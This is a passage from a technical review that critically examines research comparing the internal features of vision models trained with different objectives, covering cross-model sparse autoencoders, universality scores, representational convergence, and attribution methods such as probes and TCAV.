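When an entry fires in one model, it usually doesn't fire in both of the others. A patch counts as co-firing only if all three models fire on it, so for any one entry, the number of co-firing patches is the same in every model. A lower proportion therefore means only that the entry fires more often in that model. DINOv2's lower proportion doesn't support Thasarathan and colleagues' conclusion that SigLIP and the supervised transformer share more concepts with each other. Measuring co-firing for each pair of models would show directly whether they do.

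They also report that entries that co-fire more tend to be more important, with a correlation of 0.63 over all entries and 0.89 among those with more than 1,000 co-fires. Part of this correlation comes from how often entries fire. An entry that fires more often has more chances to co-fire and a higher average activation, which importance depends on. The correlation would be more informative among entries that fire equally often.

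### Does a loss that rewards sharing create it?

The universal autoencoder's loss rewards entries that work for all three models, so we would expect it to find some. On photographs held back from training, the code from each model predicted the activations of each of the others better than a constant guess. This is possible only if the models respond to some of the same things, so training can't merely have put unrelated features under the same number.

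The test doesn't show whether each model has the shared feature on its own. Suppose one model has five features for five breeds of dog, in perpendicular directions, and another has a single feature for all dogs. The universal autoencoder might learn one entry for "dog". In the first model's dictionary, that entry would point along the sum of the five breed directions, with a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, to each of them. The entry would activate in both models and look universal, even though the first model has no single dog feature.

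The comparison with separate autoencoders is a check on this. Thasarathan and colleagues count an entry as found by both methods if the two directions have a cosine above 0.5, which the dog entry would narrowly miss. Almost no random directions pass this cutoff, so the match rates of 23% to 38% are well above chance. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret the unmatched 62% to 77% of entries as shared concepts that separate training overlooks. But these entries could also be compromises like the dog entry, and the comparison can't distinguish the two.

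Some mismatch is expected, since retraining alone changes some features. But when Colin and colleagues retrained their autoencoder, most of DINOv2's features reappeared, compared with only 26% here. The figures may not be directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that training for shared features changes them. The entries that co-fire most are closer to those from separate training, particularly in DINOv2, so they are the best candidates for concepts the models actually share.

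Even a common entry can mean slightly different things in different models. Thasarathan and colleagues generated a picture for each model that activated the same entry as strongly as possible. For simple shapes such as curves, DINOv2's pictures showed the pattern much larger. For an entry that fires on brown grass, some models' pictures also contained birds, which suggests that animals contribute to the activation in those models.

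### Perspective, depth and printed words

The few entries with low entropy might be concepts that belong to one model. Those that fire only in DINOv2 include entries that respond to lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, groups of objects at different depths, the top face of a box, the corners of box-shaped objects and the rim of a dome. All of them relate to the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

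SigLIP's own entries respond to both things and their written forms. One fires on star shapes and on the word "star", or even some of its letters, on signs and bottle caps. Another fires on musical instruments and on printed notes.

Thasarathan and colleagues attribute both groups to training. DINOv2 has to match different crops of a picture and fill in masked parts, which may favour features that describe the geometry of a scene. In SigLIP's training data, a picture of a sign with "star" written on it probably often has that word in its caption. The explanation for SigLIP is more convincing because its training directly involves words. DINOv2 also learned from a different collection of images than the other two models, which may have contributed to its depth features.

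These are selected examples, and an entry that fires in only one model doesn't show that the others lack the information. The supervised transformer might represent perspective along several directions, none important enough to get one of the 6,144 entries. Training a linear probe for vanishing points on each of the three models would test this. Features like these may also partly explain why people did poorly with DINOv2's features in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, since "a surface that recedes to the left" is harder to guess from nine photographs than "wheel".

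### A shared dictionary with private additions

In the universal autoencoder, the models share only the numbering of the entries, and each model has its own direction for every entry. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, instead give the models a shared dictionary, plus a private one for each. Their main experiment uses the same three kinds of model: a supervised transformer, SigLIP and DINOv2.

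A fixed random projection brings all the activations to the same number of dimensions, and a single encoder turns them into a sparse code z. Each entry k has a learned gate g_k between 0 and 1, which divides its activation between the two dictionaries. The reconstruction for model i is

a_i ≈ (g ⊙ z) D_shared + ((1 − g) ⊙ z) D_i

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. An entry with a gate near 1 uses the shared dictionary, and one with a gate near 0 uses the private dictionary.

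On average, the shared dictionary alone explains 0.54 of the variance, and adding the private dictionaries raises this to 0.60. An ordinary autoencoder trained on one model at a time reaches 0.71. The shared dictionary's 0.54 is 90% of the combined 0.60, but this does not establish that 90% of what these models represent is common to all of them.

The training makes that conclusion unsafe. The loss separately penalizes whatever the shared dictionary fails to reconstruct by itself, but has no such penalty for the private dictionaries. A feature that could go in either place will therefore tend to go in the shared one. Another term rewards the models for activating the same shared entries on the same patch. Zhu and Luo also acknowledge that the split depends on the weight given to the term that pushes the gates towards 0 or 1, and that there is no principled way to choose it.

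A more basic problem with the 0.54 is that it doesn't measure how much the models have in common. Zhu and Luo calculate it by encoding and reconstructing each model's own activations, so no model has to predict another. A shared dictionary of 6,000 entries could reconstruct the activations of three models with nothing in common very well if each model used 2,000 entries that the others never used. The term that rewards common activations discourages this, but we can't tell from the variance explained how well it worked.

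Predicting one model's activations from another's code is a stricter test. Zhu and Luo report that the universal autoencoder explains 0.20 of the variance this way, compared with 0.61 when each model uses its own code. The corresponding figures for SPARC, a related method that makes all the models activate the same entries, are 0.41 and 0.55. Zhu and Luo compare the 0.20 and 0.41 with 0.54 for their own method, but the 0.54 comes from an easier task. The 0.20 and 0.41 are probably the better guide to how much these models share, though they also depend on how strongly the training encourages sharing.

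Their retrieval experiment compares models directly. They used the shared part of one model's reconstruction of a photograph to search for the same photograph among 50,000 reconstructions from another model. Searches with the shared parts succeeded up to a hundred times as often as searches with the private parts or the original projected activations, both of which did little better than chance. The success rates were still low. The projected activations are a weak baseline because nothing had aligned them across models, but the result shows that the alignment carries over to photographs that were not used for training.

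Zhu and Luo also tested the dictionary on CLIP, a model they had not used to train it. They froze the encoder, gates and shared dictionary, and trained only a linear adapter and a private dictionary for CLIP. The shared dictionary explained about 0.5 of the variance, and the private dictionary added about 0.33, for a total of 0.83. For the original three models, the private dictionary added only 0.06. This is further evidence that the division between shared and private depends heavily on the training procedure. The adapter may also have favoured the parts of CLIP's representation that suited the dictionary, so a random dictionary with its own adapter would be a useful comparison.

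DINOv2 may again be the most distinctive of the three models. Its private dictionary raised the variance explained in the projected space from 0.53 to 0.65, a larger gain than for the other two. But when the reconstructions were converted back to the original space, the gain was 0.06, the same as for SigLIP.

### Comparing models without training for agreement

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) finds concepts in each model separately and compares them afterwards, so its method does not favour concepts that the models share. It studies four vision transformers of the same size: a supervised one, CLIP, DINO and MAE. All but CLIP were trained on the same ImageNet images.

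The method defines a concept as a cluster of image regions that a layer represents similarly. The cluster can have any shape and need not lie along one direction. The method compares two layers by checking, for every pair of regions, whether both layers agree on how closely the two belong together. Suppose one model groups four regions as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another groups them as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Both group 1 with 2 and separate 4 from 1 and 2. They disagree on the other three of the six pairs, so the agreement is 0.5.

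Agreement on this measure can be very high by chance. If two models each sorted regions at random into 100 equal clusters, nearly all pairs of regions would fall in different clusters in both models, and the agreement would be 0.98. A high value therefore doesn't establish that two models share concepts, and the differences between values are more informative. The measure's precision is also limited, since repeating the clustering on the same late layer gave an agreement of only about 0.84 for most models.

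Early layers agreed more across models than late ones did, which would make sense if all four objectives require similar basic features, such as edges and textures, and the later layers then specialise. The number of clusters generally grew with depth, but this should have raised the chance level of agreement, so it doesn't explain the decline. The method also left more regions unclustered in the early layers, which could have affected the comparison. DINO and MAE agreed with each other more than either did with CLIP or the supervised model. In their sixth layers, both had clusters for blur and zebra stripes, but some clusters, including one for fountains and fog, had no close counterpart.

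The supervised model differed most in how its representation changed with depth. Its clusters changed abruptly between the ninth and tenth layers, becoming more numerous and matching the ImageNet categories much better. In CLIP, DINO and MAE, the clusters changed fairly gradually, with a break around the middle layers.

Vielhaben and colleagues also mapped the clusters in layer 11 of 12 by similarity. In the maps for CLIP, DINO and MAE, related concepts were close together. For example, dogs were in one area. DINO and MAE also grouped parts of the human body, such as necks, shoulders and legs. The supervised model's map was much less orderly, and Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that more supervision goes with less semantic structure.

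Neural collapse would help explain this, since it leaves two breeds of dog as far apart as a dog and a lorry. Individual concepts could still be clear, so the result is compatible with the finding that people understand supervised features relatively well.

But the conclusion depends largely on judging the maps by eye, and the method works least well in the supervised model's later layers, which matter most here. To make clustering feasible, Vielhaben and colleagues compressed each representation to fewer dimensions. From the eighth layer on, the compression distorted the supervised model's distances much more than those of the other models, and repeated runs gave less consistent clusters. Some of the disorder in the supervised model's map may therefore come from the compression. Measuring the distances between categories in the original representation would avoid this problem.

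## Is it the objective that makes the difference, or the data, architecture and scale?

Changing only the objective, while keeping the training images and architecture the same, often changes the representations considerably. But DINOv2, CLIP and ImageNet classifiers also learned from very different images, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from the objective. The answer also depends on what researchers measure. In most of the large comparisons, architecture and size have mattered less than the objective or the data. These comparisons cover classifiers, self-supervised models and language-supervised models, but provide little evidence about image generators.

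### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a difference in features to the objective, a researcher would ideally train networks with the same architecture on the same images, using the same amount of computation. The researcher would then study the same layer in each network, using dictionaries of the same size and a rule for selecting features that favours none of the networks. Comparing a typical ImageNet classifier with CLIP and DINOv2 violates most of these conditions.

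| | ImageNet classifier | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | About 1.2 million | 400 million | 142 million |
| Human contribution | A label for each image | A caption for each image | Curated collections that guided the choice of images |
| How the smaller versions learn | From the data | From the data | From a larger DINOv2 model |
| Layer often studied | Last layer before the category scores | Representation shared with the text network | Final representation, before the part used only in training |

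The amount of computation differs too. CLIP processed about 12.8 billion images over 32 passes through its dataset, while a classifier trained for 300 passes through ImageNet processes about 0.36 billion. Comparing the networks at equal computation would not be entirely fair either, because some methods learn more slowly than others, so one could compare them once at equal computation and again at equal accuracy.

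Comparing networks at the same layer can also favour one objective. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared networks with people's judgements of which objects are similar. In classifiers trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the category scores matched these judgements better than the layer before them did, but in networks trained with other objectives, the earlier layer was often better.

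Sparse autoencoders add a further difficulty because their features vary from run to run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of the features were common to different runs. If an autoencoder trained on a classifier had 25% of its features in common with one trained on DINOv2, but two trained on the classifier had only 30% in common, the difference between the models would explain little of the mismatch.

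The rule for selecting features matters as well, and the one that Colin and colleagues used may have suited networks trained on ImageNet categories.

No experiment can meet all these conditions perfectly. For example, labels are part of a classifier's objective but also extra data that a self-supervised model doesn't receive. Still, some sets of networks come much closer than the usual three models.

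### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used several such sets to study which properties different networks have in common. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 vision models and recorded each model's penultimate layer. The photographs come from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 kinds of object, with 12 photographs of each kind. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs i and j, and then split the resulting table S into 50 dimensions:

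S_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²)

S ≈ WWᵀ, with no negative numbers in W

Here z_i is the model's representation of photograph i, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. W has one row per photograph and one column per dimension, and each entry, called a loading, gives the strength of that dimension in that photograph. The similarity of two photographs is approximately the sum of the products of their loadings on the 50 dimensions. If a photograph of a dog has a loading of 0.9 on an animal dimension and a photograph of a cat has 0.8, that dimension contributes 0.72 to their similarity. Like reverse probing, the method gives the same result if the layer is rotated, and it doesn't require a dictionary for any model.

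The universality score measures how consistently a dimension reappears in other models. For each pair of models, Mahner and colleagues matched the models' 50 dimensions one to one so as to maximize total agreement, measured by the squared cosine between two columns. A dimension's score is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 models.

Lists without negative numbers agree somewhat by chance. With four photographs, the dimensions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) have a squared cosine of 0.25, although knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Mahner and colleagues therefore shuffled the photographs to estimate the chance level, then rescaled the scores so that chance gives about 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

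The scores ranged from nearly 0 to 0.54. Even repeated runs on the same model agreed only up to a median of 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached about 64% of the realistic maximum. Most models had both highly universal and highly specific dimensions. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so training produces the agreement.

Online raters then judged the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 representative dimensions, deciding whether they shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. The photographs shared neither for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, they shared an object or concept, with or without a shared appearance. More universal dimensions also tended to be better at grouping photographs by kind of object (correlation 0.63).

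This is good evidence that people can name most of what very different models have in common. But the dimensions that people could not interpret also mattered. Removing a model-specific dimension damaged the reconstruction of S about as much as removing a universal one. So a large part of how each model arranges these photographs seems to have no obvious description, although some of the uninterpretable dimensions may come from the factorisation rather than the model.

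The score can also hide concepts specific to one kind of training. Suppose 20 self-supervised models have the same dimension and the other 142 models have nothing like it. Each of the 20 perfectly matches 19 of the 161 others, so the dimension scores 19/161, or 0.12, and looks model-specific. Most of the 162 models are supervised, so a dimension shared only by classifiers can score much higher than one shared only by self-supervised models. Calculating universality within each family would show whether this matters.

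Similarity tables also give more weight to whatever varies most between photographs. *Representation Biases* reports that networks represent some features more strongly than others, depending on how complex the features are and how common they are in the data, and warns that this can distort comparisons. For example, DINOv2's features for perspective might contribute little to distances between photographs of single objects.

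### Changing one factor at a time

Mahner and colleagues averaged the universality of each model's 50 dimensions, then compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. In the table, ω² estimates the share of the variation between models that the grouping explains, and g is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations.

| What differs | Models | Effect size | Corrected p-value |
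|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers | ω² = 0.07 | .33 |
| Type of visual task | 23 Taskonomy networks | ω² = 0.60 | < .001 |
| Contrastive or non-contrastive self-supervision | 10 ResNet-50s | g = 1.76 | .065 |
| Training on images, captions or both | 9 vision transformers | ω² = 0.38 | .43 |
| ImageNet-1K or the larger ImageNet-21K | 12 models, matched by architecture | g = −0.18 | > .99 |

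The Taskonomy networks provide the clearest test of the objective. They all have the same ResNet-50 encoder and learned from the same images, but each learned a different task (*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*). Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on three-dimensional, geometric and then two-dimensional tasks. The object classifier scored highest and the denoising network lowest. The difference between them was 0.125, which is large compared with the median of 0.22 across all the models.

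The ω² of 0.60 may be somewhat too high. According to *Diverse task-driven modeling*, the four groups of tasks came from clustering the networks' own representations. Networks with similar representations would tend to have similar universality scores, so the grouping favours a large effect, though it doesn't explain why classification scored highest. All the Taskonomy networks scored low, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, probably because they learned from a narrow range of images.

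The low score for denoising is weak evidence about diffusion models, because this network learned to remove noise from photographs of building interiors, not to generate pictures. The 162 models include no GANs or diffusion models.

All nine transformers were trained on YFCC15M, a collection of captioned photographs. Some used SimCLR's contrastive loss on images alone, some used CLIP's loss on images and captions, and some used SLIP, which combines the two. The CLIP models had lower universality than the others, but the difference was not significant. Among the ten self-supervised ResNet-50s, those trained with contrastive methods scored higher than those trained on older tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles, but this difference was just short of significant.

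Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. That is reasonable if it means that universal dimensions can arise under many objectives and architectures, but it does not follow that the objective has no effect.

With nine models in three groups, only a very large effect could have been significant. The reported figures imply that Mahner and colleagues multiplied each p-value by five to correct for multiple tests, so ω² had to reach about 0.69. An effect as large as the one in the Taskonomy networks would have missed this threshold. The observed ω² of 0.38 is large but very imprecise, so the true effect could be zero or much larger.

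The correction is sensible because testing several factors raises the chance of a false positive. But without it, the p-values would be about .086 for the nine transformers and .013 for the ten ResNet-50s. Together with the Taskonomy result, these figures make it more likely than not that the objective affects universality. Training several networks per objective from different random starts would give a much better estimate.

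The evidence that data don't matter is also limited. Moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K made almost no difference, but both are large, varied collections of labelled photographs. Among four models that differed only in training data, the one trained on faces had a universality score of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects. Training on a narrow collection can evidently reduce universality by nearly half.

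Mahner and colleagues also compared seven CLIP models of the same size trained on different web collections. These models' scores varied less than those of seven models drawn at random from the 162. This suggests that the choice of web collection matters little. Because the randomly drawn models also differ in objective and architecture, it also suggests that at least one of those two contributes to universality.

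### Agreement with people and brains

Muttenthaler and colleagues found a clearer effect of the objective when they compared models with human judgements. In each trial, people had seen three objects and picked the odd one out. For a model, the two images with the highest cosine similarity form a pair, and the third is the odd one out. Random guessing gives an accuracy of one third, and no model can exceed about 67% because people disagree.

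Accuracy on this task was almost unrelated to ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of 0.10). ResNet-50 classifiers with different loss functions differed substantially in how much they agreed with people, while classifiers with the same loss but different architectures were similar. The number of parameters made no difference. A comparison between one classifier and one self-supervised model may therefore partly reflect the classifier's particular loss function.

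Among self-supervised models, SimCLR and MoCo v2 agreed with people more than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg did, and models trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or predict image rotations agreed least. This broadly fits the pattern in universality. But Muttenthaler and colleagues class Barlow Twins and SwAV as non-contrastive, whereas Mahner and colleagues class them as contrastive, so the two studies don't support exactly the same conclusion about contrastive learning.

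The training data also had a substantial effect. CLIP and similar models, which are trained on images with captions, agreed with people better than ImageNet models did. A very large classifier trained on JFT-3B, which contains about three billion labelled images, did about as well as the caption-trained models once Muttenthaler and colleagues linearly adjusted each representation. This level of agreement therefore does not require captions, and large, varied data may matter more.

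The linear adjustment also narrowed the differences between objectives. This suggests that the models contained much of the same information but weighted it differently. A model might, for example, distinguish animals from tools but place them closer together than people would.

The same distinction may explain why the objective had little effect in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024), which made controlled comparisons among 224 models to see which properties help to predict brain activity. Models with different objectives or architectures predicted it about equally well, while the training images had the largest effect. To predict brain activity, researchers usually fit a regression that can give any part of the representation more or less weight. If objectives mostly change those weights, the regression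 will hide the difference. Conwell and colleagues suggest that such methods may be too flexible.

Across the 162 models, those with higher universality tended to agree more with people (correlation 0.76) and to better predict activity in the visual cortex of macaques (0.74). Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, likewise found that the dimensions different networks share are the ones that best match human brain activity. Training can also change universality, which rose in eight of nine existing models when researchers trained them further to match human similarity judgements. This further training changed both the objective and the data, so the result doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

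### Consistency across image collections

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) gives the objective a larger role, but it measures something different. Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections. They calculated how similar each pair of models was on each collection, then checked whether pairs that were more similar on one collection were also more similar on others.

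Suppose three pairs of models have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on photographs of objects, and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 on medical images. The correlation between the two lists is 1, so consistency is perfect, even though two of the three similarities are lower on medical images. High consistency therefore doesn't mean that the models are alike.

The average correlation was 0.76. It was highest among self-supervised models, which had the most consistent relationships even though language-supervised models were the most similar to one another. It was lowest between classifiers and language-supervised models. Architecture appeared to matter little. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie representations to particular categories, so comparisons depend on whether a collection contains them.

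They also mention a simpler explanation, that the self-supervised models in their study were trained on very diverse tasks. If some pairs of models are very similar and others very different, moderate changes in similarity from one collection to another won't alter the order of the pairs, but if all pairs are about equally similar, small changes can reverse it.

The study also can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. All the models trained on ImageNet-21K were classifiers, only language-supervised models were trained on the largest datasets, and no language-supervised model was trained on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, but the title's claim that the objective "drives" consistency is stronger than their comparison supports.

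| Study | What it measures | Objective | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahner and colleagues | Whether single dimensions reappear in other models | Large effect across Taskonomy tasks, uncertain elsewhere | Little effect unless the data are narrow |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | Agreement with human similarity judgements | Substantial, but smaller after a linear adjustment | Substantial |
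| Conwell and colleagues | Prediction of brain activity | Small | Largest effect |
| Ciernik and colleagues | Whether relationships between models hold across image collections | Largest effect, but partly confounded with data | Small, but partly confounded with the objective |

These results mostly don't contradict one another. An objective can change which properties dominate a representation without changing much of what a regression can recover from it. None of the four studies compares how well people understand SAE features, so they can't show whether the gap Colin and colleagues found comes from the objective. But their results make it unsafe to rule out either the objective or the data as a cause.

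### Do better models become alike anyway?

The objective might matter less as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text.

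*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that part of this trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. A common measure, CKA, compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in another. When the representations have many dimensions and the sample is small, CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

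To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples in one model, repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, and found the score τ that unrelated representations exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

corrected = (observed − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.50 with τ = 0.40, and a large pair scores 0.60 with τ = 0.52. Both have a corrected score of 0.17, so the apparent increase disappears.

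The correction was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language models, with vision models that included ImageNet classifiers, MAE, DINOv2 and CLIP. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether two models agree on each example's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation barely changed and stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore seem to agree more about which examples are neighbours, but there is much less evidence that their representations as a whole become alike.

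Agreement about neighbours is a fairly weak kind of similarity. If one model places three images at 0, 1 and 10 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 3, each image has the same nearest neighbour in both. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested stricter definitions of agreement on 204 pairs of models and found that agreement weakened considerably as the definitions required similarities to match more closely.

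*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It compared language models and found a CKA of 0.864 for randomly initialised networks and 0.612 for trained ones. A shared architecture can evidently produce high similarity by itself, perhaps because untrained networks preserve much of the similarity in their inputs. This matters less for the universality scores, since untrained vision models scored near zero.

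Even if two models converged completely on the distances between inputs, their individual units could still represent different things, because a rotation changes the units but preserves the distances. The evidence for convergence also comes mostly from comparing vision models with language models, so it doesn't directly show that classifiers and self-supervised vision models become more alike as they improve.

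### Matched language models

Language models allow a cleaner comparison in one respect, because next-word prediction and masked-word prediction can use exactly the same text without labels. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita et al., 2019) compared Transformers trained on these two tasks and on translation, and tracked how much information about individual words each layer retained.

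In the next-word model, information about the current word faded in later layers as information about the next word built up. In the masked-word model, each word's representation first lost some information about the word's identity and gained information about its context, and then the top layers recovered the identity. Both patterns follow from what the top layer has to predict. In the translation model, Voita and colleagues studied the encoder, whose top layer passes information to a decoder instead of predicting words directly. The last layer therefore serves a different function under each objective, which is another reason to compare several layers.

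*Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides Ettin, a newer set of matched models that pairs encoders, which learn to fill in masked words, with decoders, which learn to predict the next word. Both kinds use the same training recipe. The models range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers can use more than 200 saved checkpoints to follow each model during training.

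The objective had a large effect on performance, and greater size or further training didn't always make up for it. An encoder with 400 million parameters outperformed a decoder with 1 billion on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while decoders did better at generating text. Training each type of model further on the other's objective didn't close these gaps.

But performance can't show whether the two kinds of model have different features. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) used Ettin models to study how language models learn the meaning of phrases such as "not to mention". Early in training, both an encoder and a decoder improved on plausible examples but didn't improve as much on implausible ones. However, the encoder had 400 million parameters and the decoder 1 billion, and the study tested the models' answers rather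 than their internal features.

No published study seems to have compared sparse autoencoder features across the Ettin pairs. Doing so would control for training data better than any comparison of DINOv2 with CLIP. But the paired models also differ in the context they can use, since an encoder can use the words on both sides of a position and a decoder only the words before it. A difference in their features could therefore come from the context as well as from the prediction task.

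## Which interpretability methods built for classifiers work on other models?

Methods that need only a network's activations, such as feature visualisation and sparse autoencoders, work on self-supervised and language-supervised models with little change. Methods that explain a class score need a substitute when the model doesn't produce one, and the choice of substitute can change the explanation completely. There is much less evidence about how well these methods work on image generators.

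### Attribution without a class score

An attribution map estimates how much each pixel contributed to one number the network computed. In a classifier, that number is usually the score for a category, such as "mud turtle". A simple method multiplies each pixel's value by the rate at which the score changes with that pixel. A self-supervised network outputs hundreds of unnamed numbers, so it isn't obvious which one to explain.

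Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, replace the class score with the similarity of two representations:

g(y) = f(x) · f(y)

b_i = a_i(g, x)

x is the image to explain, f(x) is its representation, and y is any image. Because f(x) stays fixed, the score g depends only on y. An ordinary attribution method a then gives the importance b_i of pixel i for g, evaluated at y = x. The method has to be linear, as most attribution methods are, meaning that the map for a sum of two scores is the sum of their maps.

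Suppose an image has three pixels with the values (1, 1, 2), and a network has two units:

unit 1 = 2 × pixel 1 + pixel 2

unit 2 = pixel 3 − pixel 2

The representation is (3, 1), so the score for another image y is 3 × unit 1 + unit 2, which equals 6y₁ + 2y₂ + y₃. Multiplying each coefficient by the pixel's value in the original image gives importances of 6, 2 and 2, so the first pixel matters most. The importances add up to 10, which is the squared length of the representation, 3² + 1². Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that this equality holds, up to a constant, for every linear method whose importances add up to the score it explains.

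Because the score is a dot product, rotating the representation doesn't change the map. But a unit with large values for every image gets a large weight, even if it hardly distinguishes this image from others. Subtracting the average representation first might help.

To test the method, Crabbé and van der Schaar hid the pixels it ranked highest and measured how far the representation moved. It moved much further than when they hid random pixels, both in a SimCLR network and in an autoencoder trained to remove noise from handwritten digits. This confirms that the maps highlight influential pixels, but it doesn't show that people can learn much from them.

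They also compared maps across objectives, using a digit classifier and three autoencoders trained to reconstruct, denoise or complete the digits. The classifier's maps correlated with the autoencoders' maps (0.32 to 0.44) about as strongly as the autoencoders' maps correlated with one another (0.31 to 0.39). The classifier differed slightly more from the autoencoders in which training images it represented as most similar to a test image, probably because it groups digits by label. These were small networks on a simple dataset, so the results may not extend to models like DINOv2.

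Attribution methods can also be applied to the value of a single unit. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried this on variational autoencoders, a kind of generative model, using versions designed so that each unit represents one property of the image. The maps were still hard to interpret because they show which pixels are relevant to a unit but not which property the unit represents. For example, a shape's position and size both affect where its edges are, so the maps for the two units can highlight the same pixels.

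### Adding a linear probe

A common workaround is to train a linear probe on the frozen network and explain the probe's scores. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues did this in *How to Probe* (2025) for a supervised network, three self-supervised ones (MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO) and CLIP.

The probe's map is a weighted sum of the maps for the network's units. The network determines the units' maps and the probe determines the weights, but many different sets of weights can give the same predictions. Probes usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which depends only on the differences between the category scores, so adding the same list of numbers to every category's weights leaves the loss unchanged.

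In the three-pixel example, suppose the first probe gives category A the weights (1, 0) and category B the weights (0, 1). Their scores are 3 and 1. Adding (−2, 2) to both sets of weights gives a second probe, with weights (−1, 2) for A and (−2, 3) for B, and the scores become −1 and −3. A's score is still 2 higher than B's, so the probabilities are the same, but the map for A is quite different.

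| Number explained | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Similarity (label-free) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Category A, first probe | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Category A, second probe | −2 | −3 | 4 |

The first probe's map points to pixel 1 and the second probe's to pixel 3, even though the network and all the predictions are identical. Explaining the difference between the two scores would avoid this, because both probes then give the same map, (2, 2, −2).

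Gairola and colleagues showed the same effect on photographs. They arranged images of different categories in a grid and measured the share of the positive attribution that fell on the image of the category they were explaining. Two probes with identical predictions scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

They recommend training probes with binary cross-entropy, which treats each category as a separate yes-or-no decision and so penalises an equal shift in all the category scores. The table gives the localisation scores for ResNet-50s. The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed to it.

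| Network | Cross-entropy probe (%) | Binary cross-entropy probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19 | 51 |
| MoCo v2 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 |

Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the probe is trained matters much more than how the network was trained. Changing only the probe's loss raised the scores by 18 to 40 points, which is strong evidence that the probe's training matters. But the network clearly matters too, at least with this attribution method, because DINO scores 41 points higher than CLIP with binary cross-entropy. With the usual loss, the three self-supervised networks score nearly the same, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that their representations are equally easy to localise.

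More complex probes can produce better maps. Replacing a linear probe with an interpretable three-layer one raised DINO's accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and its localisation under another attribution method from 70% to 89%. This is useful for someone who wants a well-explained classifier but a drawback for someone studying DINO, because more of the computation now happens in the probe.

Even a well-trained probe will largely miss features that don't help predict its categories. The way Colin and colleagues selected features has the same weakness.

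### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for testing whether a concept that people choose, such as stripes, affects a classifier's score for a category, such as "zebra". They collected photographs of striped things and random photographs, recorded a layer's activations for both, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish them. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary.

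Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) then measures how the zebra score h changes when the activations a move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

TCAV score = share of zebra images for which S(x) > 0

Random photographs also produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

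Only the second part of the method requires a class score. Researchers can find a vector using only activations and example images, so they can find one in any network that accepts images. They can also use the vector without a class score, for example to sort pictures. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

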